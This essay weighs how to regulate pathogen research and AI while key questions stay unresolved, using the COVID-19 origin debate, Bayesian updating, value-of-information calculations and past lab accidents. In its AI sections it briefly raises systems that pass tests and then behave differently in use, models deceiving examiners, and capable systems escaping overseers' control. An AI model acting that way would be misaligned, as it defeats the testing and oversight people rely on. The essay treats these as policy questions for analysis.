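# Acting on catastrophic risks when the question behind the policy may never be settled: COVID-19's origin, biosafety and AI

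## Why the COVID-19 origin question and the main AI questions may stay open

Governments sometimes have to regulate a dangerous activity, such as research on dangerous pathogens, before anyone has answered the question that made regulation seem urgent. COVID-19 was first noticed in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose Institute of Virology did extensive research on coronaviruses, and many people came to suspect that the outbreak had begun with that research. *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by a World Health Organization advisory group, estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. Stricter rules on such laboratories would seem easy to justify if a laboratory accident caused those deaths, but would need other support if the virus came from wild animals. Seven years on, nobody has established which it was. Laboratories still work on viruses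 that could start another pandemic, so a government that waits for the answer before changing its rules is in effect choosing to keep the current ones.

Lawmakers face a similar problem with AI. They have to decide what, if anything, to require of the companies that build the most capable systems, while experts disagree about how fast those systems will improve and whether anyone can keep them safe.

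As early as October 2021, an article in Think Global Health argued that governments should act without waiting for the origin question to be settled. Because China was unlikely to open its laboratories to outsiders, the article argued, governments should use the public attention to fix known gaps in training, procedures and incident reporting at laboratories everywhere. That seems right for training and reporting, which are worth having whether or not the pandemic began in a laboratory. The case for acting now is much less clear for a ban on a whole class of experiments, which could stop a lot of useful research and whose benefit depends on how often research starts outbreaks.

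### Two hypotheses, and no first case

The natural-origin hypothesis is that the virus, SARS-CoV-2, passed to people from wild animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The laboratory hypothesis is that someone caught it during research, either while collecting samples in the field or through a safety lapse in a laboratory.

The laboratory hypothesis does not require that anyone altered the virus. But much of the argument about rules concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, and specifically work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. If a researcher caught an unmodified bat virus in a cave, that would matter for rules on fieldwork and protective equipment, but would have little bearing on gain-of-function experiments. So even if the laboratory hypothesis were confirmed, regulators would still need to find out what kind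 of work led to the outbreak.

To settle COVID-19's origin, investigators would like to trace the first patient and whatever infected that patient. Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* pointed out in August 2026 that nobody has identified a "case one", and nobody has found an infected source animal either. Bats carry related viruses, but the known ones are too distantly related to be the direct ancestor. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, put the closest known relative at 96.8 percent genetic similarity, while a direct ancestor would have to exceed 99 percent. Genetic traces show that traders sold several wild species at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market, which played a large part in the early spread, but there has been no thorough investigation of the farms and suppliers those animals came from.

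According to WHO (2025), China has also not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. WHO asked for the health records of laboratory staff too. Some of this material almost certainly exists, since American intelligence analysts assess that the Wuhan Institute of Virology keeps blood samples and health records for all its laboratory personnel. Institute officials have said that every employee's sample tested negative for antibodies to the virus, but WHO has not received the records needed to check this.

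### Where official views stand in 2026

The WHO advisory group, a panel of 27 outside experts, concluded in June 2025 that the available scientific data best supported an animal origin, but it could not say when, where or how the virus first reached people. The panel did not estimate how likely a laboratory accident was, writing that it could neither rule one out nor prove one without the Wuhan records. "Best supported" does not quite mean "most likely" here. The published data lean towards animals partly because nobody has published the data needed to assess a laboratory accident. One member resigned from the panel two weeks before publication, and three others, from institutes in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors.

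American intelligence agencies have disagreed about COVID-19's origin since their first joint assessment in 2021. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three more could not settle on either. By 2023, the FBI (moderate confidence) and the Department of Energy (low confidence) both favoured a laboratory origin, for different reasons, while the CIA and one other agency remained undecided.

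In January 2025 the CIA changed its assessment and judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence, while still calling both origins plausible. According to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*, the agency had no new intelligence and had reanalysed existing material. A National Intelligence Council memo from the same month shows that the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while the Council and four agencies favoured a natural one. The memo became public only in June 2026, in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, after that campaign group had sued for it. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting. The released copy redacts the agencies' names and what the reporting contained, so the public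 cannot tell how firmly each agency now holds its view.

The count of five against three is weak evidence, because most of the judgments with a published confidence level were made with low confidence and the agencies draw on much of the same material.

President Trump's White House expresses no doubt that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. On 18 April 2025 (the date given in Axios' *White House pushes COVID lab leak theory with new website*, 2025), it replaced the government's COVID information site with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a page whose subtitle refers to the "true origins" of the disease. Two of the page's claims go beyond most of the official reports, as CTV News' *White House touts COVID-19 lab leak theory on new website* noted. One is that the virus has a biological characteristic not found in nature. WHO's advisers examined the genome and found no evidence for deliberate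 manipulation that outweighed the evidence of similar changes in natural coronaviruses. The other is that proof of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. That argument would be stronger if someone had traced the market's suppliers. The same reasoning also counts against a laboratory leak, since the American agencies reported in 2023 that they had no indication the Wuhan institute held the virus, or a close ancestor of it, before the pandemic.

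In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing Director of National Intelligence, went further still by releasing a set of documents under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a reference to Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described the Wuhan work as "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak. Even a reporter for U.S. Right to Know, a group that had sued for such records, judged in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the press release went beyond what the documents appear to show.

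China's government is just as firm in the other direction. In an April 2025 white paper, it declared the search for origins within China finished and blamed frozen goods from abroad. WHO's advisers disagreed that the search was finished and found no new evidence that frozen goods had brought in the virus.

### The disputed questions about AI

A crux is a disputed factual question whose answer would change what a person thinks should be done. People could settle many disagreements about AI and still want the same laws, but three of these disagreements are cruxes.

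The first AI question is how soon AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks. A treaty or a new regulator takes years to set up, so someone who expects such systems within three years will want measures that work with existing laws and staff. If they are thirty years away, it is reasonable to worry that rules written now won't suit the technology that is eventually built.

A related key question is whether progress in AI will speed itself up. AI can do AI research, so better systems might help build still better ones at a growing pace, though shortages of computing power and slow experiments might limit that pace. If AI greatly speeds up its own progress, very little time could pass between the first clear warning and a system that is hard to control, which would make a policy of waiting for warnings before acting much riskier.

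The last question is how hard it is to make AI reliably do what its developers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere but doesn't guarantee it. If ordinary testing and correction are enough, AI resembles other product-safety problems. But if a capable system can pass its tests and then act differently in use, passing is weaker evidence of safety, and the case for limiting development itself is stronger.

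These questions interact. Rapid self-acceleration would bring the date forward and leave less time to fix an alignment failure. Someone who thinks alignment is easy may not care much about the date, as far as safety is concerned.

### Three ways a question can stay open

Evidence can disappear or be withheld, and both have happened with COVID-19. If nobody took a sample from the first patient, or from the animal that infected that patient, no government can supply one now, but China could still release the staff health records. The US government is also withholding material. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that a retired CIA officer disputes the official claim that no more can be released. The officer says the intelligence reports remained readable after redaction. WHO had asked other governments for their intelligence reports but had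 not had access to them by June 2025, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

As with COVID-19's origin, evidence about AI is withheld, but much less of it is lost. Companies keep many test results and training details to themselves, but a legislature can require them to disclose this information. That is one purpose of process regulation, which covers how developers work and what they must document or report. Substantive regulation, by contrast, limits what they may do. If a test result goes missing, someone can usually run the test again.

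A question can also stay open because decisive evidence would come only with the disaster. This is the worst difficulty with AI alignment. Researchers can study today's systems in detail and build artificial situations that tempt them to misbehave, but the direct test of whether a system much more capable than its overseers would stay under their control is to build one. The COVID-19 origin question does not have this problem, since the pandemic has already happened, though without providing decisive evidence of how it began. But regulators of pathogen research face the same problem as alignment researchers when they ask whether a line of work will one day start a pandemic.

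Finally, new evidence may not settle a question, because the parties can reject it or read it in opposite ways. If China published complete laboratory records that contained nothing suspicious, people who already believe in a cover-up would doubt them. People can also disagree in good faith. The American agencies attribute their differences largely to how each weighs intelligence reporting, scientific publications and the gaps in both, and the CIA changed its position based on material it already had. Axios reported that Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response, has also come to think a laboratory leak more likely, though he says nobody in the United States knows for sure. In AI, when a model deceives its examiners in a test, one expert may see an early warning and another the product of a contrived set-up. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties do not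 know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that should produce them.

The comparison between COVID-19 and AI fails in one important respect, because the origin of COVID-19 is a single past event with a fixed answer, while AI keeps changing and evidence about it keeps arriving. New evidence about the origin can come only from archives, witnesses, stored samples or further sampling of animals. Some disputed questions about AI will resolve with time. In twenty years, for example, everyone will know whether the forecasts of short AI timelines made in 2026 were right. Researchers can also deliberately produce new evidence about AI, which they cannot do for the events of autumn 2019, but a finding about this year's systems may not hold for next year's. The origin question may never be answered, whereas the worry with AI is more often that answers may come too late to use. Pathogen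 research is a closer parallel to AI because it also continues, and its accidents add to a record that people can study.

### Choosing before the answer comes

Regret, in the technical sense, is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available to someone who knew the answer. Several methods for choosing without knowing the answer are designed to keep regret small.

A robust policy does acceptably well under every answer that seems plausible, though it may not be the best under any of them. For example, a traveller with no forecast might pack a light waterproof jacket, which is too warm for sun and too thin for a storm but adequate in either. A no-regret policy is at least as good as every alternative under every answer. If two shops sell the same umbrella, buying the cheaper one is right in any weather. Very few laws meet that standard, because nearly every law imposes a burden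 on somebody. Politicians usually use "no-regret" to describe a low-regret policy, which has only minor downsides if the feared risk proves small, like a smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. For example, a refundable ticket costs more, but it can be worth the extra to someone who will learn next week whether a meeting is on. In AI policy this reasoning often takes the form of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified measure if specified evidence appears. A developer might promise to withhold a model if tests show that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a promise helps only if the evidence can appear before the harm does and the parties agree beforehand on what will count as evidence. Two of the three ways in which questions stay open therefore directly threaten it.

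How hard to look for the answer depends partly on the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to be if someone answers the question first. That value is zero if no answer would change the choice, just as a forecast is no use to someone who will carry an umbrella anyway. It also depends on which decision is at stake. After the CIA's shift, Senator Tom Cotton said that the most important thing now was to make China pay, and a claim of that kind depends almost entirely on the origin of the virus. The origin hardly matters to a decision to repair a laboratory's ventilation. Rules on risky experiments fall between these two cases, and the origin matters more to them if learning it would greatly change the estimated hazard rate. The hazard rate is the probability that a given kind of disaster, here a pandemic that begins with research, occurs in a stated period, such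 as a year or a decade.

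## How much the answer would change the estimated risk

Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would raise most people's estimate of the hazard rate for research-related pandemics, but how far it should rise depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. We can use probability theory to calculate the rise exactly from a given starting belief, but nobody has good figures for those beliefs, so the worked examples below use invented hazard rates, costs and losses.

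### Alexander's argument that one event should change little

In January 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that whether COVID-19 was a lab leak should make very little difference to how much people worry about lab leaks. People already knew before the pandemic that researchers handled dangerous viruses and that safety precautions sometimes failed, so an informed person should have had some estimate of how often research would start a pandemic. If COVID-19 was a leak, it is one more data point of the sort this person expected every few decades, and if it wasn't, the laboratories may simply have been lucky.

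Alexander started from a 20 percent chance per decade that a lab leak would cause a pandemic. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak would raise his estimate to 27.5 percent, and proof that it wasn't would leave it at 19 or 20 percent. Anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5 percent should probably want to ban it at 20 percent too. The statistician William Briggs quotes these figures in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, though he thinks the argument is absurd.

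Behind these figures are two rival theories. On one, leaks are common and the hazard rate is 33 percent per decade. On the other, they are rare and it is 10 percent. Someone who finds the theories equally likely has an overall estimate halfway between them, 21.5 percent. Statisticians call such starting beliefs a prior, and they revise a prior with Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each theory by the probability that it gave to what actually happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. If COVID-19 was a leak, the probability that leaks are common becomes

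$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.33}{0.5 \times 0.33 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 0.77$$

The new estimate is 0.77 × 33 percent plus 0.23 × 10 percent, or 27.7 percent. If COVID-19 was not a leak, the decade passed without a research-related pandemic. The probability of such a decade was 67 percent if leaks are common and 90 percent if they are rare, so the probability that leaks are common falls only to 43 percent, and the estimate falls to 19.8 percent.

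### A sceptic would have much more to learn

The small change comes from the numbers Alexander chose. Suppose that someone in 2019 was 95 percent sure that laboratories almost never start pandemics, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent per decade, or one in ten thousand years, and gave the remaining 5 percent to a much higher rate of 20 percent per decade. Their overall estimate would be 1.1 percent per decade. Proof of a leak would raise the probability of the higher rate from 5 to 91 percent and the overall estimate to 18.3 percent, almost seventeen times what it was. Proof that there was no leak would lower the estimate only to 0.9 percent.

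| Estimated chance of a research-related pandemic per decade | Alexander's prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before COVID-19 | 21.5% | 1.1% |
| COVID-19 proved to be a leak | 27.7% | 18.3% |
| COVID-19 proved not to be a leak | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| Unsettled, leak 21% likely | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| Unsettled, leak 50% likely | 23.7% | 9.6% |

The sceptic learns more from a leak because the sceptic's two theories are so far apart relative to the overall estimate. If *m* is the estimate beforehand and *v* is the variance, the usual measure of how widely the possible hazard rates spread around it, then

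$$\text{estimate after a leak} = m + \frac{v}{m} \qquad \text{estimate after no leak} = m - \frac{v}{1-m}$$

If someone were completely certain that the hazard rate was 1.1 percent, their estimate would have a variance of zero. They would see even a proven leak as bad luck and would have no reason to raise the estimate. So two people who gave the same figure in 2019 could rightly react differently to the same discovery if one was more certain of that figure than the other.

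This sensitivity is normal for rare events. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), a statistics paper, warns that the prior can strongly influence the result when the data are expected to contain about one such event or none. A prior with a sensible average can still cause this problem, because most of its weight may be on values close to zero.

Alexander accepted that people should update a lot after an event they had thought nearly impossible. His argument is therefore strongest for people who already took leaks seriously, and his own starting figure may be too high. Modelling by the company Metabiota, described by the Center for Global Development, put the chance of a pandemic on COVID-19's scale at 2.5 to 3.3 percent a year, or roughly 22 to 29 percent per decade. If that covers every cause, a hazard rate of 21.5 percent from research alone would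 leave little room for natural pandemics. Alexander also suggested that leaks might cause 20 percent of pandemics. Applied to Metabiota's figures, that share would put the hazard rate from research at about 4 to 6 percent per decade. The record of actual laboratory accidents is a better check than either guess.

### Estimating the risk while the origin is unknown

Someone who doesn't know the origin can still revise the estimate by averaging the two possible results, weighted by the probability of a leak. If a leak is 50 percent likely, Alexander's prior gives 23.7 percent and the sceptical prior gives 9.6 percent. The sceptic's estimate should therefore be almost nine times as high as in 2019, even without proof. Keeping the old estimate until an investigation finishes is a mistake, because a serious suspicion is already evidence.

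To bring the sceptic to 50 percent, however, the evidence as a whole, including the fact that a pandemic happened at all, would have to be about 90 times more likely if there was a leak than if there wasn't. For someone with Alexander's prior, a ratio of less than four would be enough. Alexander similarly argued that a person who thought leaks extremely unlikely should also be slow to conclude that COVID-19 was one.

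Published estimates of the probability of a leak differ widely. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 168 experts from 47 countries, mostly virologists and epidemiologists. On average, the experts put the chance of a research-related accident at 21 percent and of a natural origin at 77 percent. Only 15 percent of the experts invited took part, and the survey left out countries without political freedom, including China. If the chance of a leak is 21 percent, Alexander's estimate stays at its pre-pandemic 21.5 percent, while the sceptic's rises to 4.6 percent.

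In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, Levin (2025) estimated odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak. Levin multiplied four ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12), each measuring how much better a leak explains a piece of evidence than a natural origin does. One ratio concerns where and when vendors at the Huanan market fell ill. Even if every ratio were three times too high, the combined odds would still be about 184 to 1, so critics have to dispute the model itself and not only its precision.

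Some did so in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One point was that Levin's analysis covers the market version of the natural-origin hypothesis, not vaguer accounts of an animal origin. This matters a great deal because evidence against a market origin could favour a farm or a trader elsewhere as well as a laboratory. There was also a general complaint that a calculation shouldn't be called "Bayesian" unless its author fits a model to data and justifies every step, especially the prior. Alexander's example would fail that test, though he openly called it "fake Bayesian math".

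The weighted average, a method philosophers call Jeffrey conditioning, also requires that new evidence affect the hazard estimate only by changing the probability that COVID-19 came from a leak. Evidence about Wuhan could easily break this condition. If China released health records showing that laboratory staff often caught the viruses they studied, the estimated hazard should rise even if the same records proved that none of them had caught COVID-19.

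### What it would be worth to know

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give a formula for the value of information. They start from the net benefit of each policy, which is the value of what it achieves minus its cost. For a question such as the origin of COVID-19, the formula is

$$E_{\text{origin}}\Big[\max_{a} E(\text{NB}_a \mid \text{origin})\Big] - \max_{a} E(\text{NB}_a)$$

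Here *a* stands for a policy, NB for its net benefit and *E* for an average over whatever remains uncertain. The first part is the net benefit a government can expect if it learns the origin and then picks the best policy. The second part is the net benefit it can expect from the best policy it could choose today. Jackson and colleagues call the result the expected value of partial perfect information, "partial" because other things, such as the true hazard rate, remain unknown. It is the most any investigation of the origin could be worth, since a real investigation might end without a clear answer.

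Suppose laboratory reforms cost $60 billion a decade and prevent 30 percent of the expected losses from research-related pandemics, each of which would cost $10 trillion. At a hazard rate of 1 percent per decade, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the reforms save $30 billion, which is less than they cost. At 2 percent, they save $60 billion and break even. The action threshold is therefore 2 percent, the hazard rate above which the policy saves more than it costs.

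Under Alexander's prior, the estimate is 27.7 percent if COVID-19 came from a lab leak and 19.8 percent if it didn't. Both are far above 2 percent, so the government should adopt the reform either way, and knowing the origin wouldn't help it decide.

Under the sceptical prior, the reform is clearly worthwhile after a proven leak, with a net benefit of about $488 billion. If there was no leak, it saves only $27 billion, for a net loss of $33 billion. Suppose again that a leak is 50 percent likely. The estimated risk is then 9.6 percent, and the government should adopt the reform straight away. Learning the origin would help only if there was no leak, because the government could then avoid the $33 billion loss. Since there is a 50 percent chance of that, the information is worth about $16 billion.

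In this example, the case for starting the reform doesn't depend on the answer, which is valuable because it might show that the reform is unnecessary. For a sceptic who thinks a leak is less than about 6 percent likely, the estimate is below the threshold, so the government should hold off, and the answer is valuable because it might show that the reform is needed. The answer's value peaks at about $31 billion at the threshold, where the choice is closest.

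More generally, the origin matters to a decision only if the action threshold lies between the estimate after a leak and the estimate after no leak. That range is 0.9 to 18.3 percent for the sceptic and 19.8 to 27.7 percent for someone with Alexander's prior. Cheap measures, such as better accident reporting, have thresholds below both ranges. A ban on a whole field of research could have a very high threshold once the government counts the lost vaccines and treatments as part of the cost. With Alexander's prior and the same 30 percent reduction in losses, the origin would matter only for a measure costing about $595 billion to $830 billion a decade.

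The method requires a government to express deaths, money and lost knowledge in a single unit, and to treat a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion as just as bad as a certain loss of $100 billion. A government that especially wants to avoid catastrophes would act at a lower hazard rate, and one that can't agree on any probabilities needs a different kind of rule.

### Tabarrok's case that the origin matters

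The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *What Follows from Lab Leak?* (2025) that the origin matters "on the margin". The research in Wuhan was not especially unusual or advanced, and he guessed that 500 to 1,000 laboratories could make a virus as deadly as SARS-CoV-2. That number is growing, and the work is becoming cheaper and easier. If one such laboratory caused the pandemic, the others are more dangerous than most people had thought.

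Tabarrok argues that learning COVID-19 was a leak should raise the estimated total risk, even though it would also give people less reason to worry about animals. Natural pandemics were already a familiar danger, so one more or one fewer barely changes the estimate of how often they occur. Leaks are a relatively new source of risk, so evidence that they can kill millions adds more to the total than the lower estimate for natural pandemics takes away. As in the sceptical example, the estimate changes most when people had little experience of the risk and started with a low figure. Tabarrok and Alexander can both be right about the mathematics while describing people with different priors.

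Tabarrok wants an international inspectorate for high-containment laboratories, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to arrive unannounced. Other proposals would allow risky experiments only after a review and only in laboratories at the two highest of the four biosafety levels, have journals reject papers whose authors can't document their precautions, and keep the highest-level laboratories away from big cities and hurricane zones.

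Most of these proposals probably don't need a lab leak to justify them. Tabarrok himself argues that COVID-19 did tens of trillions of dollars of damage, far more than upgrading laboratories would cost. The larger the possible loss, the less the case for a cheap precaution depends on where COVID-19 came from. In the invented example, raising the loss from $10 trillion to $30 trillion lowers the action threshold from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent. The sceptic's estimate of the risk is above that even if COVID-19 was natural, so the reform is worth its cost either way and the value of knowing the origin falls to zero.

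The origin may matter more for where precautions go. When Ackerman and colleagues asked the experts to imagine proof of a research-related accident, 42 percent said they would think the next pandemic more likely to start that way too, while 47 percent would not change their view. Yet 74 percent would change their minds about how to prevent the first human infections, compared with 46 percent after proof of a natural origin. They mostly suggested stricter oversight of laboratories if the cause was an accident, and focused on wildlife markets and contact with wild animals if the origin was natural. In both cases, the great majority of specific suggestions were for stronger measures. Knowing the origin could therefore help a government divide a limited budget between farms and laboratories, even if it should spend money on both.

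### Missing priors and faulty models

Briggs objects that Alexander's calculation starts from a belief that hardly anyone held. If asked in autumn 2019 for the chance that a deadly virus would leak from a laboratory, most people would have said "How would I know?", and Briggs thinks that was the rational answer. The meaning of "lab leak" and the facts people considered relevant also changed as the argument went on. Bayes' rule updates belief in a fixed hypothesis, so it can't describe a debate in which the hypothesis keeps changing.

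This is a good objection to the claim that the public overreacted. People who had never thought about leaks had no considered estimate to leave unchanged, and many of them were learning for the first time that such research existed. The objection is less helpful to a regulator, who still has to allow or forbid the research. A regulator with no idea of the hazard rate could start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent per decade as equally likely, then adjust for, say, eight past decades without a research-related pandemic. That gives an estimate of 10 percent, which rises to 18 percent if COVID-19 came from a leak and falls to 9 percent if it didn't. Learning that it was a leak would roughly double this regulator's estimate, a much bigger change than Alexander's and a much smaller one than the sceptic's.

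The estimate also depends on how much weight those eight quiet decades should get. A similar question arose in nuclear power after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counted the disaster as a single new accident and estimated its effect with four statistical models. In the model that assumed a constant accident rate for all reactors since the 1950s, the estimated rate rose by only 8 percent. A model that combined the accident record with engineers' earlier risk estimates gave about the same increase. In a model that allowed safety to improve steadily over time, the estimate more than tripled. The last model gave recent years more weight than distant ones, and its estimate rose about 44-fold according to the paper's results, though the abstract gives a factor of ten.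 *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014) again found a larger increase with a model that gives recent years more weight than with the standard models.

The same accident can therefore look like a small addition to a long record or the end of decades of apparent safety, depending on whether the record of old reactors is useful evidence about present ones. If Tabarrok is right that more laboratories can now do dangerous work at lower cost, the quiet decades before 2019 are weak evidence about today's risk, and a proven leak should change the estimate more than it would in a model that assumes a constant accident rate.

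Accidents can also show that the method behind an estimate was wrong. Reactor builders and operators had put the chance of core damage at less than one in a million per reactor per year. Raju (2014), *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight reactors with such damage in about 15,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per 1,900. That many would be practically impossible if the industry's figures were right. Engineers reach very low figures by multiplying the chances that separate safety systems will fail, which works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. An estimate of laboratory risk that multiplied the failure rates of masks, air filters and staff training would have the same weakness if a badly run laboratory neglected all three. Alexander acknowledged that a dramatic event can reveal a deeper flaw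 in a model.

Raju added that the accident record, though it refutes the industry's figures, is too short to give a reliable figure in their place. Proof of a single leak would likewise be strong evidence against the belief that laboratories almost never start pandemics, but one event isn't enough to show how often they do. In the sceptical example, the estimate rises to 18.3 percent largely because the risk under the more dangerous of the two theories happened to be 20 percent. If it had been 5 percent, proof of a leak would have raised the estimate to only 3.7 percent.

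A single hazard rate also does not distinguish fieldwork from gain-of-function experiments, so a government that relied on one figure for both might ban the wrong activity. The hazard may have changed since 2019. The pandemic could have lowered it by making laboratories more careful, or raised it by attracting more people and money to research on dangerous viruses.

### Why a dramatic event still matters politically

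Alexander conceded that dramatic events matter a great deal for coordination, even when they teach informed people very little. His example was the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Many people in Hollywood already knew about sexual abuse in the industry, but each had reason to fear speaking out alone. Once the accusations were public, everyone who wanted change could expect others to join in, and a campaign that had looked hopeless became possible. A proven lab leak could help people coordinate on biosafety in the same way. It would also persuade people who don't believe a disaster can happen until it has happened.

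The value-of-information formula leaves out this effect if we treat every policy as available from the start. Suppose the government has Alexander's prior and a leak is 50 percent likely, but the legislature will pass the $60 billion reform only after proof of a leak. An investigation certain to find the truth then has a 50 percent chance of leading to a reform with a net benefit of about $770 billion, so the investigation is worth about $385 billion. The same investigation was worth nothing when the government could act without proof.

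If campaigners present a lab leak as the main reason for reform, new evidence for an animal origin would give their opponents an easy argument against reform, even though, on these figures, it would still be well worth its cost.

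## What the record of laboratory accidents shows without COVID-19

People were worried about laboratory accidents well before COVID-19. In June 2014, dozens of employees at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with live anthrax. Within weeks, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous influenza virus by mistake. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, these incidents came shortly before a federal pause on new funding for some gain-of-function research. *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards* (Parker, 2023) cites a 2019 World Bank and WHO report that warned, weeks before the outbreak in Wuhan, that an accidental escape could start a pandemic.

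These warnings don't prove that the danger was large. Nobody is known to have caught a disease in the 2014 incidents. The case for reform before 2020 depends on how often pathogens escape from laboratories and how likely an escape is to cause a pandemic. There is a fair amount of evidence about escapes, but very little about their chance of causing a pandemic.

### Documented escapes

Laboratory infections are almost as old as bacteriology. Wain-Hobson's *Lab Acquired Infections* mentions an investigation of 50 typhoid cases among laboratory workers going back to 1885, six of them fatal. The table lists the main modern cases in which a pathogen infected laboratory staff or escaped from a research or production site.

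| Place and date | Disease | Cause | Known toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, England, 1978 | Smallpox | Virus from a university laboratory; its route is disputed | 2 cases, 1 death |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax | A military plant released spores into the air | At least 66 deaths |
| Singapore, 2003 | SARS | A student worked with a contaminated sample | 1 case |
| Taipei, 2003 | SARS | A researcher cleaned up a spill | 1 case |
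| Beijing, 2004 | SARS | Staff apparently used virus that they wrongly thought was inactivated | 9 cases, 1 death |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth | Virus probably leaked from drains at a site shared by a laboratory and a vaccine maker | Livestock at 8 premises, no human cases |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Brucellosis | A vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and blew live bacteria out with its waste gas | Over 10,000 infections, no reported deaths |

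After smallpox had disappeared from nature, it killed a medical photographer in Birmingham who worked one floor above the smallpox laboratory. Her mother caught a mild case. Koblentz (2024), in *Origins of COVID-19*, notes that the last known cases of both smallpox and SARS came from laboratories, and that both viruses spread to a few people outside them.

These escapes had different causes, but all were ordinary human failures that better maintenance and checking could catch, such as expired disinfectant, leaking pipes and a mislabelled or contaminated sample. They support basic safety reforms whatever happened in Wuhan, but they are very weak evidence about gain-of-function research, since none required a pathogen that anyone had made more dangerous.

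The small death tolls are a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Anthrax doesn't normally pass between people, brucellosis rarely does, and foot-and-mouth is a disease of livestock. SARS spreads mostly from people who are already visibly ill, so health officials could find and isolate patients. How far a virus spreads depends mainly on the virus. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) found that the source of the first infections matters little once a contagious pathogen has started a local outbreak. This weakens Billauer's argument, in *Does It Really Matter How the COVID-19 Pandemic Started?*, that COVID-19 looks more like past natural outbreaks than past leaks because leaks have killed so few people. Billauer still suggests mandatory outside inspections of high-containment laboratories, much as Tabarrok does.

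### Fifteen years to settle Sverdlovsk

Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected the military plant. The argument continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city to interview survivors and victims' families.

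Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. Meselson's team found that in early April 1979 most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on one particular day. The team published this evidence in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. The exact mechanical fault is less certain, but Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it.

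An origin dispute can therefore end even after a government has lied about it for years. But the anthrax investigators had an advantage that investigators in Wuhan lack. The anthrax victims did not infect one another, so each case marked a place the spores had reached. COVID-19 passed from person to person, so a map of early patients' homes may show where the virus spread rather than where it started.

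During the fifteen years it took to settle Sverdlovsk, any plant with the same weakness could have had another accident.

### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 an influenza virus practically identical to one last seen in 1951 reappeared and spread around the world. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so this one had probably spent much of the intervening time in a freezer. Koblentz thinks the likely cause was a live vaccine that its makers had not weakened enough, or a vaccine trial in which researchers deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus.

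The virologist Ron Fouchier disagrees that the 1977 pandemic is evidence against modern laboratories. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he wrote that nobody knows what happened, that laboratories then had limited containment, and that researchers were testing both weakened and ordinary strains on people. Both views could be correct. If a vaccine trial released the virus, research had already started a pandemic four decades before COVID-19, but better air filters and locked freezers might not have prevented it.

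When the regulator with no starting opinion estimates the hazard rate from past decades, counting the 1977 flu as a research-related pandemic doubles the estimate from 10 to 20 percent per decade. This one disputed event changes the estimate about as much as proof of a leak in Wuhan would, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

### Infections that nobody records

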